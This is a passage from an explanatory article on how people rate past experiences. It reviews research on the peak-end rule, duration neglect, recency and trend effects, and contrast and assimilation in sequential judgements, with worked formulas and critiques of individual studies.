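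The clearest peak-end effect came from the question about life in general, the only one that didn't ask about the four weeks. People answering that question have no reason to weight the surveyed moments equally. Scharbert and colleagues point out that people may use recent feelings to judge how their situation has developed.

The study may underestimate the effect of the peak, because the average peak was 5.49 on a scale that stops at 6. Most people's peaks were at or near the top, so they differed little from one another. When the researchers replaced the single best moment with the best week, the best week had a weight of 0.21 in the estimates of average response, higher than the single moment's but still below the mean's 0.49. However, the best week supplies about a quarter of all the ratings and has a correlation of 0.89 with the mean. Scharbert and colleagues warn that some of the increase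 may be a statistical artefact.

The mean also has an error that doesn't show up in correlations, which would be perfect even if everyone's overall rating were exactly one point above the mean of their moment ratings. In this study, people remembered being happier, more anxious and more stressed than their moment ratings implied. For happiness, the average moment rating in the combined sample was 3.83, while averaging the peak and end ratings gives about 4.7. Participants rated their happiness over the four weeks at 4.18 on average, and those who estimated their average response put it at 4.26. Both figures are between the mean and the peak-end value. The comparison is rough because one of the four samples did not answer these questions, and a general tendency to exaggerate feelings could also explain why the remembered ratings were above the mean.

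Ratings of single days show a similar mixture. In *How was your day*, Neubauer and colleagues (2020) found that people's end-of-day ratings agreed fairly well with the average of their ratings during the day, but end-of-day ratings of negative feelings leaned slightly towards the worst and most recent moments.

Even a slight bias toward the peak and end could matter in medicine, where standard questionnaires ask patients to sum up their symptoms over the past week or two. Horwitz, McCarthy and Sen (2024), in *A review of the peak-end rule in mental health contexts*, conclude that researchers have studied the rule too little in this setting to say which patients it affects most, or when.

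### Experiences with good and bad parts

The formula needs a single peak. A film of an amputation has an obvious one, but a holiday has both a best and a worst moment, and the formula doesn't specify which to use.

Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in *From Experience to Memory*, when they showed 40 students a virtual-reality film of about fourteen minutes. The viewer wakes up as an android, to the delight of two scientists. One of them later kills the other and switches the viewer off. The students divided the film into segments and rated each from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive). On average, they gave their best segment 7.3, their worst 2.4 and the last 3.8. The peak-end average is 5.5 if the peak is the best segment and 3.1 if it is the worst.

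Strijbosch and colleagues tested both versions of the peak-end average, and neither significantly predicted how positively the students rated the whole film immediately afterwards. The best segment alone accounted for 42% of the variance in those ratings, and the average of all segments accounted for 29%. About a week later, the average of all segments accounted for 46%, the best segment for 24%, and the peak-end average based on the best segment for 29%.

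The students also rated how calm or excited they had felt. The average best predicted their overall excitement immediately after the film, at 47% compared with 27% for the peak and the end. A week later, both figures were 44%.

Strijbosch and colleagues conclude that the rule does not extend to rich, varied experiences and that it loses its predictive power over time. Forty students are too few to establish either claim. Explaining 29% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.54, which in a sample of this size has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.28 to 0.73. The students also rated the segments after the film had ended and they had given their first overall rating. The segment ratings therefore relied on memory too, and the students may have adjusted them to fit the overall rating they had just given.

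Other studies of experiences with several parts also have results that don't fit the simple peak-end formula. Miron-Shatz (2009), in *Evaluating Multi-episode Events*, found that overall ratings were related to the lowest point but not to the highest or the last. In experiments with 123 listeners at a recital of six pieces, ratings of the whole recital followed the average of the listeners' ratings of each piece, not their feelings from moment to moment. If people combine their earlier judgements in this way, a long piece counts no more than a short one. They would then be neglecting duration because they average over episodes, not because they rely on the peak and the end.

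The end may also matter more for good feelings, and the peak more for bad ones. In one American survey, interviewers phoned 1,812 adults on seven consecutive evenings and asked how much of the day they had felt various emotions. On the last evening they also asked about the whole week. In predicting the weekly ratings of positive feelings, the average day had a weight of 0.71, the last day 0.22 and the peak day practically zero. For negative feelings, the weights were 0.63 for the average day, 0.21 for the peak day and practically zero for the last day.

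One explanation is that people remember bad experiences better than good ones. The worst day of the week stands out, while good days blur together, so people judge their positive feelings by how they have felt most recently. But daily reports are already summaries from memory, and results from ratings made in the moment are less consistent. In a smaller study by the same researchers, people's ratings of their positive feelings over a single day depended on the peak and not on the end, the opposite of the weekly pattern.

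Scharbert and colleagues found that peaks mattered more than endings for anxiety, which fits the phone survey. They found no effect of endings for stress. For energy, a higher peak went with a lower overall rating after controlling for the mean, which neither the peak-end rule nor the explanation from memory predicts. No single pair of weights for the peak and the end fits all these feelings.

### A peak-end effect without duration neglect

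In a conference poster, Li and Lapate report an experiment in which 60 students watched sequences of four to seven very short film clips, some pleasant and some unpleasant. The researchers asked whether the students weighted the clips equally or by length in their overall ratings. Suppose a student feels 2 out of 9 during a six-second clip and 8 during a two-second clip. The plain average is 5. The average weighted by duration is (6 × 2 + 2 × 8) ÷ 8 = 3.5, because the unpleasant clip took up three-quarters of the time.

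Li and Lapate found that the students took the length of the clips into account but still gave extra weight to the peak and the end. The effect came mainly from negative ratings, and the ending had more influence in longer sequences. Students who made larger errors in remembering how long the unpleasant clips had lasted also gave overall ratings further from the duration-weighted average.

These results add to the evidence that the two patterns can occur separately, but they concern a different kind of duration from the experiments with short and long films. Doubling the length of every clip would not change the duration-weighted average, so the students could be sensitive to what share of a sequence was unpleasant and still neglect how long the whole sequence lasted. The students also answered questions about how long the clips were, which may have drawn their attention to duration.

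### Changing the ending while keeping the average the same

Correlations leave doubt about which rule people follow, so experiments that change part of an experience are more informative. But even the randomised colonoscopy trial doesn't show which rule patients followed. The milder ending lowered the average pain as well as the final pain, so a patient who averaged every minute would also have given the procedure a better rating.

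The size of the improvement fits the peak-end rule somewhat better than a plain average. Patients' overall ratings improved by 0.5 points, while the peak-end average calculated from the trial's figures fell by 0.45 and the mean by 0.2. This is only a hint, because patients used different scales during and after the procedure, and the difference in overall ratings has its own margin of error.

Experiments with gifts have the same ambiguity. Students who received a highly rated DVD followed by an average one were less satisfied than students who received only the highly rated one, and children reacted similarly to a chocolate bar followed by bubblegum. Later experiments with children and adults put limits on this result. Even where it holds, it is not evidence for the peak-end rule over the mean, because the peak-end average equals the mean when there are two gifts and the better one comes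 first.

A better test keeps the contents of an experience the same and changes only their order. Aldrovandi, Bridger and colleagues did this in *Retrospective and Prospective Evaluations of Mammography Screening Narratives* (2022). They had 807 women read about a breast-screening visit on eight successive screens. Two screens described bad events (a distracted examiner and a painful compression), and the rest were neutral. The bad events came at the start, middle or end, while a control group read only neutral descriptions. The women then rated from 0 to 100 how satisfied they would be with the visit as a whole.

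Women who read about the bad events at the end gave lower ratings than those who read about them in the middle, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. That difference is small, but there would be none if readers gave each screen equal weight. The peak-end rule also predicts lower ratings for a bad ending than for a bad start, but that difference was not statistically significant. The order of events had no detectable effect on how likely the women said they would be to return for another screening.

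All three versions with the bad events got much lower ratings than the neutral one, and when the events happened made far less difference. The women were judging a story, not their own pain, but the result is hard to reconcile with either rule in its pure form. An average with some extra weight on the ending fits both this result and the answers about happiness in general better. The peak-end formula is still a convenient approximation of such a judgement, but for many experiences the plain average is as good. Whichever is closer, experiments have found that a milder ending can improve the rating of an unpleasant experience.

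## Why later moments weigh more

Three effects could explain why a patient rates a painful procedure well when it ends gently. The final moment may get extra weight just for being last, which is an *end effect*. Every moment may count for less the longer ago it happened, so that the last minute outweighs the one before it, which outweighs the one before that. This is a *recency effect*. Or the patient may simply like that the pain got better, which is a *trend effect*. Researchers often treat the three as one, partly because many experiments can't distinguish them.

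### Three formulas and one uneven visit

Suppose a visit to the dentist has n moment ratings, x₁ to xₙ. Each effect has its own formula for the overall rating.

End effect: rating = (1 − a) × mean + a × last

Recency effect: rating = (xₙ + λxₙ₋₁ + λ²xₙ₋₂ + …) / (1 + λ + λ² + …)

Trend effect: rating = mean + c × (last − first) / (n − 1)

Here a is the extra weight on the last moment. Each new moment multiplies the weight of every earlier one by λ, which is between 0 and 1. The fraction in the trend formula is the average change from one moment to the next, and c is how much the person cares about it. With a = 0, λ = 1 and c = 0, all three formulas give the plain mean.

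Every formula gives a visit that gets steadily worse, such as 2-5-8, a higher discomfort rating than its reverse, 8-5-2. An experiment that compares only those two visits can show that order matters, but not why. The formulas differ on visits where discomfort both rises and falls. The table uses a = ½, λ = ½ and c = 1.

| Discomfort profile | Mean | End effect | Recency effect | Trend effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
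| 3-8-2-4 | 4.25 | 4.13 | 3.93 | 4.58 |
| 4-2-8-3 (the reverse) | 4.25 | 3.63 | 4.27 | 3.92 |
| 6-8-2-4 (a worse start) | 5.00 | 4.50 | 4.13 | 4.33 |

The sequence 3-8-2-4 is worse than its reverse, 4-2-8-3, under the end and trend formulas because it finishes at 4 instead of 3. The reverse is worse under the recency formula because its 8 comes just before the end and still has half the weight of the final moment.

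In the last row, the opening discomfort of 3-8-2-4 rises from 3 to 6, with everything else unchanged. This makes the visit worse under the end and recency formulas but better under the trend formula, because discomfort now falls over the visit instead of rising. A person who cares enough about improvement will therefore give a better rating to a visit with a more painful start.

The ranking of the two visits can depend on how a researcher measures the trend. The average change uses only the first and last ratings, because the ups and downs in between cancel out. A straight line fitted to all four ratings slopes slightly down for 3-8-2-4 and slightly up for its reverse, so a trend formula based on that slope would rank the visits in the same order as the recency formula does.

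### What comes to mind at the moment of rating

Endings may weigh more because people judge an experience by whatever they can most easily recall. Recent and distinctive events are both easy to recall, so this would explain the weight of peaks as well as endings. If this explanation is right, anything that makes the last moment harder to remember, such as a delay filled with another task, should also reduce its effect on the rating.

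In 1986, the social psychologists Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park argued that people who know they will have to judge an experience form their judgement as it happens. This is a reason to doubt that memory matters so much. If the judgement is complete when the experience ends, a short delay shouldn't change which moments count.

In *Retrospective Evaluations of Sequences*, Aldrovandi, Poirier and colleagues tested the memory account on people who knew they would have to give a rating. Participants read lists of six words, one at a time, and rated how pleasant each list was from 0 to 100. Most lists contained one unpleasant word among neutral ones, at the start, in the middle or at the end. After each rating, participants typed the words that came to mind.

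In the experiment that tested delay, 79 people rated half of the lists immediately. Before rating the other half, they spent ten seconds typing every second letter of the alphabet after a letter they were shown. The delay made people less likely to recall an unpleasant word from the end of a list and improved their ratings of those lists by about half a standard deviation. When the unpleasant word came at the start or in the middle, the delay made no reliable difference to recall or ratings. This pattern would not occur if people had finished forming their impression during the list.

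The other experiments provide weaker support. In one, participants rated lists with an unpleasant word 15.7 points below the neutral lists if they later recalled the word, and 8.5 points below if they didn't. But some words may be both more unpleasant and more memorable, which would produce the same gap even if memory didn't affect the ratings. In another experiment, a gap of about ten points remained when 113 people took an unexpected memory test, so the link does not arise only because people are preparing for a test.

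An earlier study by Montgomery and Unnava (2009) found that a delay could reverse a preference. Participants read about a holiday with incidents that ranged from a bad sunburn to an enjoyable festival. Those who rated it immediately preferred a holiday that got better, while those who rated it after a delay preferred one that got worse.

Memory can also favour beginnings. In the first word-list experiment, an unpleasant word at the start lowered the rating at least as much as one at the end. Aldrovandi and colleagues suggest that people silently rehearse the first items of a list. They found no such effect with short stories told in slides, where only the last position had extra influence. None of the three formulas above gives extra weight to a beginning. Extra weight on the beginning could explain why, in the mammography experiment, ratings were lower after a bad ending than after a bad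 middle, but not clearly lower than after a bad start.

Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because endings also influenced the people who judged printed profiles. The word-list results are consistent with either people judging from memory alone or people forming an impression as they go and then adjusting it based on what comes to mind.

### Whether being last is enough

The marketing researchers Stephanie Tully and Tom Meyvis reproduced results that look like end effects but found evidence that other processes were responsible. They conclude that an episode does not have a disproportionate influence on the rating simply because it comes last.

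Other processes could produce what looks like an end effect. Adding a period at a discomfort of 4 to the end of the dental visit 2-5-8 changes the last rating, but it also lowers the mean, turns a steady rise into a rise and a fall, and puts a mild period right after a severe one, which may make it feel even milder. Any of these changes could improve the overall rating. A researcher can separate some of them by putting the extra period at the start instead. The visit 4-2-5-8 has the same mean as 2-5-8-4, so a patient who averages the moments will rate the two alike, and only a patient who gives extra weight to late moments or to improvement will prefer 2-5-8-4.

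Judgements of whole lives have the same ambiguity. *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* found that people rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. They also rated a terrible life as more desirable when some only moderately bad years were added. The paper attributes both results to people giving heavy weight to the end of a life. The results are inconsistent with people adding up the value of each year, but simple averaging would also produce them.

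An experiment with three monkeys raises the separate problem of how to decide where an experience ends. *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys* reports that the animals preferred a sequence of rewards of sizes 2-2-2-8 to the sequence 2-2-2-8-1, although the second contains more reward in total. An average explains that too, since the extra 1 lowers it from 3.5 to 3. But the monkeys also preferred 2-2-2-8-0, where the 0 is an empty interval, to 2-2-2-8-1. If the 0 counts as a moment, the plain mean and all three formulas predict the opposite, because 1 is better than 0 and everything else is equal. The preference makes sense if the monkeys took the sequence to end with the last reward, the 8.

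### Tests with a right answer

A rating of how pleasant a list of words was can't be checked against a correct answer. To test whether people overweight late moments even when they are trying to count every moment equally, researchers have therefore used tasks with a correct total and paid participants for judging it accurately.

In 2012, the political scientists Gregory Huber, Seth Hill and Gabriel Lenz studied how people weigh recent performance, using a game modelled on elections. Participants received payments over a series of rounds and then decided whether to keep or replace the "incumbent" responsible for them. The researchers told them to weight all the rounds equally and gave them a financial incentive to do so. Participants who learned about the decision late still gave too much weight to recent rounds. Those who learned about it earlier showed less of this bias, which fits the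 idea that people keep a better running account when they know they will need one. Participants also gave recent performance more weight when rhetoric drew attention to it. In another experiment, a lottery unrelated to the incumbent affected the decision.

In *Choice mechanisms for past, temporally extended outcomes*, Vestergaard and Schultz (2015) showed 61 men streams of coins on a screen. The men first bid real money on single coins of different sizes, so the researchers knew what each coin was worth to each man. The men then watched two streams, at about three coins a second, and chose the one they wanted. Their payment depended on the total value of the coins in the streams they chose, and the order of the coins did not affect it.

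In one experiment, 20 men compared streams of coins whose values followed many different patterns. The average value of the coins had by far the strongest influence on their choices. Beyond their effect on the average, a more valuable last coin made a stream more attractive and a more valuable first coin made it less attractive. Recency and a liking for improvement both predict this penalty for a good start. A pure end effect doesn't, because the first coin should make no difference once the average and the last coin are fixed.

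In a second experiment, with only eight participants, the shorter stream contained some of the coins from the longer one, so it was never worth more. When neither stream rose nor fell, participants chose the longer one 79% of the time. When both had the same coins in opposite orders, they chose the rising one 78% of the time. When a long falling stream competed with a short rising one, they chose the long one only 57% of the time, which is not distinguishable from chance. In a larger group with a more balanced design, participants chose the worse stream 29% of the time when it was rising and 13% of the time when it was falling.

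Vestergaard and Schultz then asked whether recency or a liking for improvement explained these choices better. Their recency model is a running total that leaks:

yₙ = λ × yₙ₋₁ + xₙ

In the leaky total, each new coin shrinks the old total by the factor λ and then adds its full value. The weights are the same as in the recency formula above, but they aren't divided by their sum, so a longer stream can still have a higher total. In the rival model, people add up the coins correctly and then favour the rising stream by a fixed amount. The leaky total was the best of six models for 13 participants, and the fixed preference was the best for 8. For 5 others, a correct sum without any bias was enough.

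The leak was mild. Among participants who had one, the time constant averaged 12.2 seconds, so a coin's weight fell to about 37% after that time. In a stream of fifteen coins, which lasts about five seconds, the first coin would count about two-thirds as much as the last. Eight participants showed no leak.

The model also shows that recency is hard to separate from trend. Vestergaard and Schultz interpret the leak as the result of people comparing each new coin with what they have accumulated so far, so that a falling stream keeps disappointing them. The researchers don't claim to know whether people dislike decline or enjoy growth, because either would lead to the same choices.

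Five years later, Vestergaard and Schultz (2020) repeated the task in a brain scanner for *Retrospective Valuation of Experienced Outcome Encoded in Distinct Reward Representations*. They classified 17 of 27 men as mainly suboptimal because earlier coins faded quickly from their running totals. These men chose the worse stream 27% of the time, compared with 11% for the other ten. The dividing line was arbitrary, but other groupings gave similar results. Some participants noticed that the large coins sometimes came early and sometimes late, and said they tried not to let this affect their judgement.

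Activity in the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that responds to rewards and threats, followed the true total of a stream. Activity in the anterior insula, a fold of the cortex, followed the "markdown", the difference between the true total and the leaky one. The signal for the total was stronger in men who chose well, and the signal for the markdown was stronger in those who chose badly. If this is right, people who choose the worse stream still have the correct total, but a penalty for decline sometimes outweighs it.

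That interpretation goes further than the data. The markdown is calculated from the researchers' model, and a correlation with brain activity doesn't show that the insula causes bad choices. The streams also lasted only four to seven seconds. The behavioural result is better supported, and it shows that some people overweight late moments even when doing so costs them money.

### The preference for improvement

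Christopher Hsee and Robert Abelson proposed in 1991 that satisfaction depends on how fast an outcome is changing as well as on its level. On this view, an investor whose shares gain £100 in a week is happier than one whose shares take a year to gain the same amount. The trend formula accounts for this speed because it divides the total change by the number of steps.

In experiments with painful heat and pressure, Ariely (1998) found that people's overall ratings depended strongly on how intense the pain was at the end and how it changed during the second half. Pain that rises late also ends high, so the two influences are hard to separate.

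The best-known evidence that people like improvement comes from choices about future events. In a 1993 paper, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students about free dinners at a French and a Greek restaurant. Of those who preferred French food, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when they chose between two schedules that included both dinners, 57% wanted the Greek one first and the French one a month later. People who are impatient for a single pleasure may still save the best for last when they see it as part of a sequence. The preference for improvement weakened when the events were far apart. Most people wanted to visit an irritating aunt before seeing friends if the visits were on consecutive weekends, but they were about evenly divided if the visits were six months apart.

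These choices do not show how people rate past experiences. Someone planning two dinners can look forward to the better one, which is a good reason to put it last and has nothing to do with memory. A rising sequence may also be a sign that things will keep improving, in which case people who give the ending more weight are partly predicting what comes next.

Not everyone saves the best for last, either. *Preference-based serial decisions are counterintuitively influenced by emotion regulation and conscientiousness* describes a 2014 study of people eating sushi, who generally either started with their favourite piece or kept it until the end. Rhesus monkeys strongly favour taking the best item first when they choose one at a time, but they prefer whole sequences that end with the best item. An animal's preference between whole sequences can therefore differ from the order it follows when choosing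 step by step.

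## How comparison with other experiences shifts a rating

A patient who has a filling a week after a painful root canal may rate the filling as mild, although the root canal was not part of the visit. When a rating moves away from the thing a person compares it with, psychologists call this a *contrast effect*. When it moves towards that thing, they call it *assimilation*. Graeber and Enke (2026), in *Comparisons*, describe both with one formula, which for ratings looks like this:

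rating = (1 − w) × rating without the comparison + w × comparison

A positive w means assimilation and a negative w means contrast. Suppose the patient rates the root canal 9 for discomfort and would have rated the filling 5 if she had never had a root canal. She rates the filling 6 if w is 0.25 and 4 if w is −0.25.

### A different feeling or a different number

A day at 10 °C feels warm after a week of frost and chilly after a heatwave. Here the earlier days change the feeling itself. Comparison can also change how a person uses the scale. A patient who has only had fillings might rate the pain of a bad one an 8. After a root canal, she might rate an identical filling a 5 to leave room at the top of the scale, even if it hurts just as much.

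Both effects lower her ratings, but they affect total utility differently. If the root canal made the filling hurt less, she suffered less, and her lower ratings are correct. If she only changed what the numbers mean, her ratings now understate her pain. For example, rating three moments 5 instead of 8 lowers the total from 24 to 15, even though she felt the same pain. An accurate record of experience should therefore include the effect of comparison on what she felt, but not its effect on how she used the scale.

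Ratings alone rarely show whether a comparison changed how an experience felt or only how people used the scale. A scale with a natural zero helps, because people can't redefine "pleasant" and "unpleasant" as easily as 5 and 8. *The importance of context* reports an experiment with such a scale. Participants rated a moderately painful stimulus −1.2 on average in a control condition, on the painful side of zero, but 1.1, on the pleasant side, when it came as a relief. Their feelings about receiving it also rose from −0.8 to 2.3, and those whose feelings improved most tended to rate the sensation as most pleasant. Because the average rating crossed zero, the stimulus probably did feel different, though some participants may have been describing their relief rather than the sensation.

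### Endowment and contrast

A past experience can also affect present happiness directly. In 1991, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin, in *Endowment and Contrast Effects in Judgements of Well-being*, argued that a memorable event has two opposing effects. A wonderful holiday gives pleasure whenever a person remembers it, which they call an *endowment effect*. It also raises the standard for later holidays, which is a contrast effect. With a bad event the directions reverse, because the memory hurts but makes the present look better. In a simple form, the account is:

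well-being now = present event + e × past event − c × past event

Here e is the strength of endowment, c is the strength of contrast, and zero means neither good nor bad. Suppose tonight's dinner is worth 2 and a spectacular dinner last month was worth 10. If e is 0.2 and c is 0.3, the diner's well-being tonight is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the spectacular dinner has made tonight worse. If c is only 0.1, her well-being is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. A rating shows only the balance of the two effects. If they are equally strong, they cancel out, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the earlier dinner didn't matter.

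Griffin and Gonzalez (2013), in *Endowment and contrast*, ask when a spectacular meal or holiday adds to happiness and when it becomes a standard that later ones fail to meet. The answer may depend partly on how similar the events are, since a great dinner is an obvious comparison for another dinner but not for a concert.

Tversky and Griffin also studied how people expect comparisons to affect them. For example, one job might pay $50,000 while everyone else there earns $55,000, and another might pay $45,000 while everyone else there earns $40,000. *Consuming experience* (Morewedge, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) summarizes the 1991 work as showing that people who choose the higher salary in such cases typically predict they would be happier in the other job. This finding is about what people expect to feel, and they can be wrong about that.

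There is more direct evidence that reminders of worse times improve people's judgement of the present. *Happiness and Memory* (Liberman, Boehm and colleagues, 2009) describes a 1979 experiment in which participants heard either a realistic and appalling description of living conditions at the start of the twentieth century or an idealised one. Those who heard the realistic description reported more satisfaction with their own lives. In another study, people with chronic pain reported a better mood after remembering a time when they had been worse off.

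Liberman and colleagues also asked people in Israel and the United States how they tend to think about their past. Happier people were more likely to say that they still enjoyed their good memories (a correlation of 0.31 among 97 Israeli students) and less likely to say that they compared the present with better times. These correlations can't show whether the way people use their memories makes them happy or whether happy people find it easier to enjoy the past.

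Endowment resembles assimilation, since both can raise a rating after a good experience. But endowment is a pleasure that the person feels now. If a friend asks a diner how happy she is, her pleasure in remembering last month's dinner belongs in the answer, but it should not count if he asks how good tonight's dinner was. Both effects also depend on what comes to mind. Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, argue that people judge their happiness on the spot, from whatever information is accessible.

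### Judging an item against a whole set

People often have more than one experience to compare with. In the 1960s, the psychologist Allen Parducci developed *range-frequency theory* to predict how they judge an item within a set. The theory combines two measures of the item's position:

range value = (item − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

rank value = (rank − 1) / (number of items − 1)

The range value is how far the item is along the range from lowest to highest. The rank value is the share of the other items that rank below it. The judgement is a weighted average of the two. Experiments have usually found roughly equal weights, although the range value counts for more when the presentation draws attention to the extremes.

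Suppose a diner eats five meals with objective qualities of 10, 20, 30, 50 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 100. The range value of the meal worth 50 is (50 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10) = 0.5. It is better than three of the other four meals, so its rank value is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. Weighting the two values equally gives a judgement of 0.625, which converts to 0.625 × 4 + 1 = 3.5 on a five-point scale. The table compares this with two other sets of meals.

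| Five meals | Range value of the 50 | Rank value of the 50 | Judgement of the 50 | Rating of the 50 | Average rating of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 50, 90 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 3.5 | 2.75 |
| 10, 50, 70, 80, 90 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.775 | 4.1 | 2.96 |

The same meal is rated a full point lower in the second set, where most of the other meals are better, even though the best and worst meals are the same in both sets. But the diner's average rating is higher in the second set, because most of its meals are near the top of the range. *Being paid relatively well most of the time* applies this prediction to wages and reports that people are more satisfied when most payments are near the top of the range and a few are low. It also lists earlier evidence for the prediction from judgements of sweet drinks, tips and personalities.

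In the third set, the best meal is worth 60 instead of 90 and the others are unchanged. The total quality falls from 200 to 170, but the average rating rises from 2.75 to 2.96 because the meals worth 20, 30 and 50 get higher ratings without the 90 for comparison. The diner is happier without the exceptional meal if the ratings reflect her feelings, but if they only reflect how she uses the scale, her best meal is worse with no benefit to her.

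Parducci believed that the theory described an inner judgement, and that happiness depends on how often events fall near the top of a person's range. People who make up their own categories follow the same pattern as people who use a fixed scale, which supports the idea of an inner judgement. But some of his examples could equally be explained by how people use the scale. *Decision contamination in the wild* (Vinson, Dale and Jones, 2019) describes one in which people rated poisoning a neighbour's barking dog as more evil after judging the theft of a hotel towel than after judging the use of guns on striking workers. They may have thought the poisoning equally bad in both cases, but had different examples in mind of what the highest numbers were for.

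### Speed dates, share prices and reviews

Decisions without a rating scale at least partly avoid this problem. At a speed-dating event, participants meet a series of partners and say yes or no to each. Bhargava and Fisman (2014), in *Contrast Effects in Sequential Decisions*, found that people were less likely to say yes to a partner if the previous one had been attractive. Men accounted for almost all the effect, which was strongest for moderately attractive partners and weakened with experience.

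Instead of seeing the next partner as less attractive by contrast, participants might be learning how attractive the group is and raising their standards, or limiting how many times they say yes. If so, partners from earlier in the evening should matter too. Bhargava and Fisman found an effect only of recent partners, which they consider more consistent with an error of perception. Yes-or-no answers still don't completely rule out a change of standard, because a man could find the next woman just as attractive as he otherwise would but briefly demand more before saying yes.

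In another speed-dating study, *The impact of emotions on romantic judgments (2019)*, people who felt happier or more excited after one conversation were less attracted to the next partner, so a good mood does not seem to make the next partner more appealing.

Hartzmark and Shue, in *A Tough Act to Follow*, found a similar pattern among investors, who treat a company's earnings news as more impressive if other companies' news the day before was disappointing. The effect appears in share prices, so it is not limited to answers on questionnaires.

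Vinson and colleagues looked for contrast in online ratings, using 2.2 million Yelp reviews of businesses and more than four million Amazon reviews of films and television series. They compared each star rating with the average of the same reviewer's other ratings. On both sites, each extra star in the previous review was associated with a current rating about 0.16 stars lower relative to that average. The association was weaker for earlier reviews, falling to about 0.03 stars on Yelp and 0.01 on Amazon for a review seven places back. Even the previous review accounted for at most about 3% of the variance. Vinson and colleagues hope researchers will eventually be able to remove this influence from ratings.

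The method of comparison may have produced part of the pattern, because the reviewer's average includes the previous rating. Suppose one reviewer's only two ratings are 5 stars and then 3, and another's are 1 star and then 3. The 3 is two stars below the first reviewer's other rating and two stars above the second's, even if neither was influenced by what came before. The Yelp data contain only about four reviews per person, so a single rating can change the average a lot.

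This arithmetic would also make the relation weaker for reviews that are further apart. Only people with at least eight reviews can have two that are seven places apart, and a single rating affects their averages less. Vinson and colleagues found no relation when they shuffled the reviews, and they argue that this rules out regression to the mean. However, if the shuffle sometimes paired a rating with itself, it would also have cancelled the effect of the arithmetic.

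They also mention another explanation, that people may choose their next restaurant more carefully after a terrible meal and rate it higher because the food is better. For both reasons, the reviews are weaker evidence of contrast than the speed dates, where participants did not pick the next partner.

### Contrast that people expect but do not experience

People expect contrast with a previous experience to affect their enjoyment even when it doesn't. *The Time Course and Impact of Consumers' Erroneous Beliefs* (Novemsky and Ratner, 2003) reports four experiments on this, some using jellybeans. The jellybeans went from a good flavour to a neutral one to a bad one, or in the reverse order. People expected to enjoy the neutral jellybean more when it followed the bad one, but those who ate it reported no such difference.

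Participants correctly remembered after a short delay that there had been no contrast, but after a long delay they recalled a contrast they had not experienced. This error disappeared if they had focused on their enjoyment while eating. Comparison can therefore distort an overall rating even if it did not affect ratings made during the experience, because people reconstruct the experience from their beliefs about how contrast works.

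Morewedge and colleagues investigated why people make the wrong prediction. In five experiments, some Harvard students ate potato crisps and others only imagined eating them. All marked a 143-millimetre line to show how much they enjoyed the crisps or expected to enjoy them. The experiments also included another food that was either better than the crisps, such as chocolate, or worse, such as sardines. The table gives the average marks in millimetres.

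| Role of the other food | Imagined, better food | Imagined, worse food | Eaten, better food | Eaten, worse food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisps | 75 | 115 | 97 | 94 |
| After the crisps | 49 | 102 | 102 | 114 |
| In the room, never eaten | 56 | 90 | 82 | 72 |
| On the table, one crisp every 15 seconds | 72 | 109 | 100 | 89 |
| On the table, one crisp every 45 seconds | 79 | 105 | 75 | 108 |
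| Other crisps, eaten first | 83 | 86 | 75 | 99 |

In the first four rows, students who imagined eating expected a strong contrast, but those who ate reported no reliable difference. Morewedge and colleagues argue that comparing two foods takes attention, and eating takes up much of that attention. The contrast did appear when the students ate very slowly or when the other food was a better or worse brand of crisps, which is easier to compare.

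If sardines had simply made people use the scale differently, the ratings of both imaginers and eaters would have shifted, since both groups marked the same line. The evidence that eaters feel no contrast is not strong, however. The first experiment had only about eleven students in each group, too few to rule out a moderate difference. In all five experiments, the key difference between imagining and eating only just reached statistical significance. Morewedge and colleagues also caution that eating may take more attention than other experiences do.

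If the explanation is right, it would fit the strong contrast in speed dating, where participants can easily compare one partner with the next and are there to judge them.

### When the previous item pulls a rating towards it

In other series of judgements, researchers find assimilation, where a rating moves towards the one before it. *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* describes an analysis of the "Idol" television contests, in which singers tended to get worse evaluations after a weak contestant than after a strong one. It also describes an experiment in which judges scored gymnasts. Their scores moved towards the previous score when the judges believed that the gymnasts had the same nationality, and away from it when they believed the nationalities differed.

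*Sequential effects in preference decision* also found assimilation when people rated how much they liked two items in succession. It suggests this happened because participants had no reason to use the earlier item as a standard. On this account, people assimilate two items when they treat them as similar and contrast them when they look for differences. But people contrasted the crisps because the crisps were similar enough to compare, so similarity alone doesn't predict which way a rating shifts.

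A better explanation may be that the previous item pushes a rating away from it (contrast), while the previous answer pulls the rating towards it (assimilation). Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, found both effects when people judged the attractiveness of faces and the agreeableness of ringtones. When the researchers gave feedback on the value of the preceding item, the contrast disappeared but the assimilation only weakened. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a British study from 2021 in which people looked at a face without rating it and then rated the next one. With no previous answer to influence them, their ratings showed contrast.

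Graeber and Enke propose a more general version of this idea, in which people who are unsure how to turn the facts they have to judge (inputs) into a judgement (an output) use an earlier case as a guide. Suppose someone has to name the lowest payment she would accept for transcribing 1,200 Greek letters, and learns that another person asked for $50 to transcribe 900. At the same rate, she would ask for about $67. If the other person's $50 was for only 600 letters, she would ask for $100. A larger workload for the other person lowers her answer (contrast), while a higher payment raises it (assimilation).

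In Graeber and Enke's experiments, people's answers moved in these directions for payments, investments and estimates of probability. They also classified 102 earlier papers and found that 101 fitted the pattern. They acknowledge that the classification was partly subjective, and most of the papers measured only an input or only an output.

When someone reviews a series of restaurants, a good meal can lower the rating of the next one by comparison (contrast), while a high star rating can pull the next rating up towards it (assimilation). Good meals usually get more stars, so the two influences work against each other, and their combined effect can be contrast, assimilation or nothing. The direction found in one set of ratings is therefore a poor guide to the direction in another.

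The theory also predicts that comparisons matter less to people who are sure how to answer. To test this, Graeber and Enke had participants state their lowest acceptable payment for a range of workloads before they made their actual choices. This reduced the influence of the other person's workload and payment by more than 40%.

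## How expectations enter a rating

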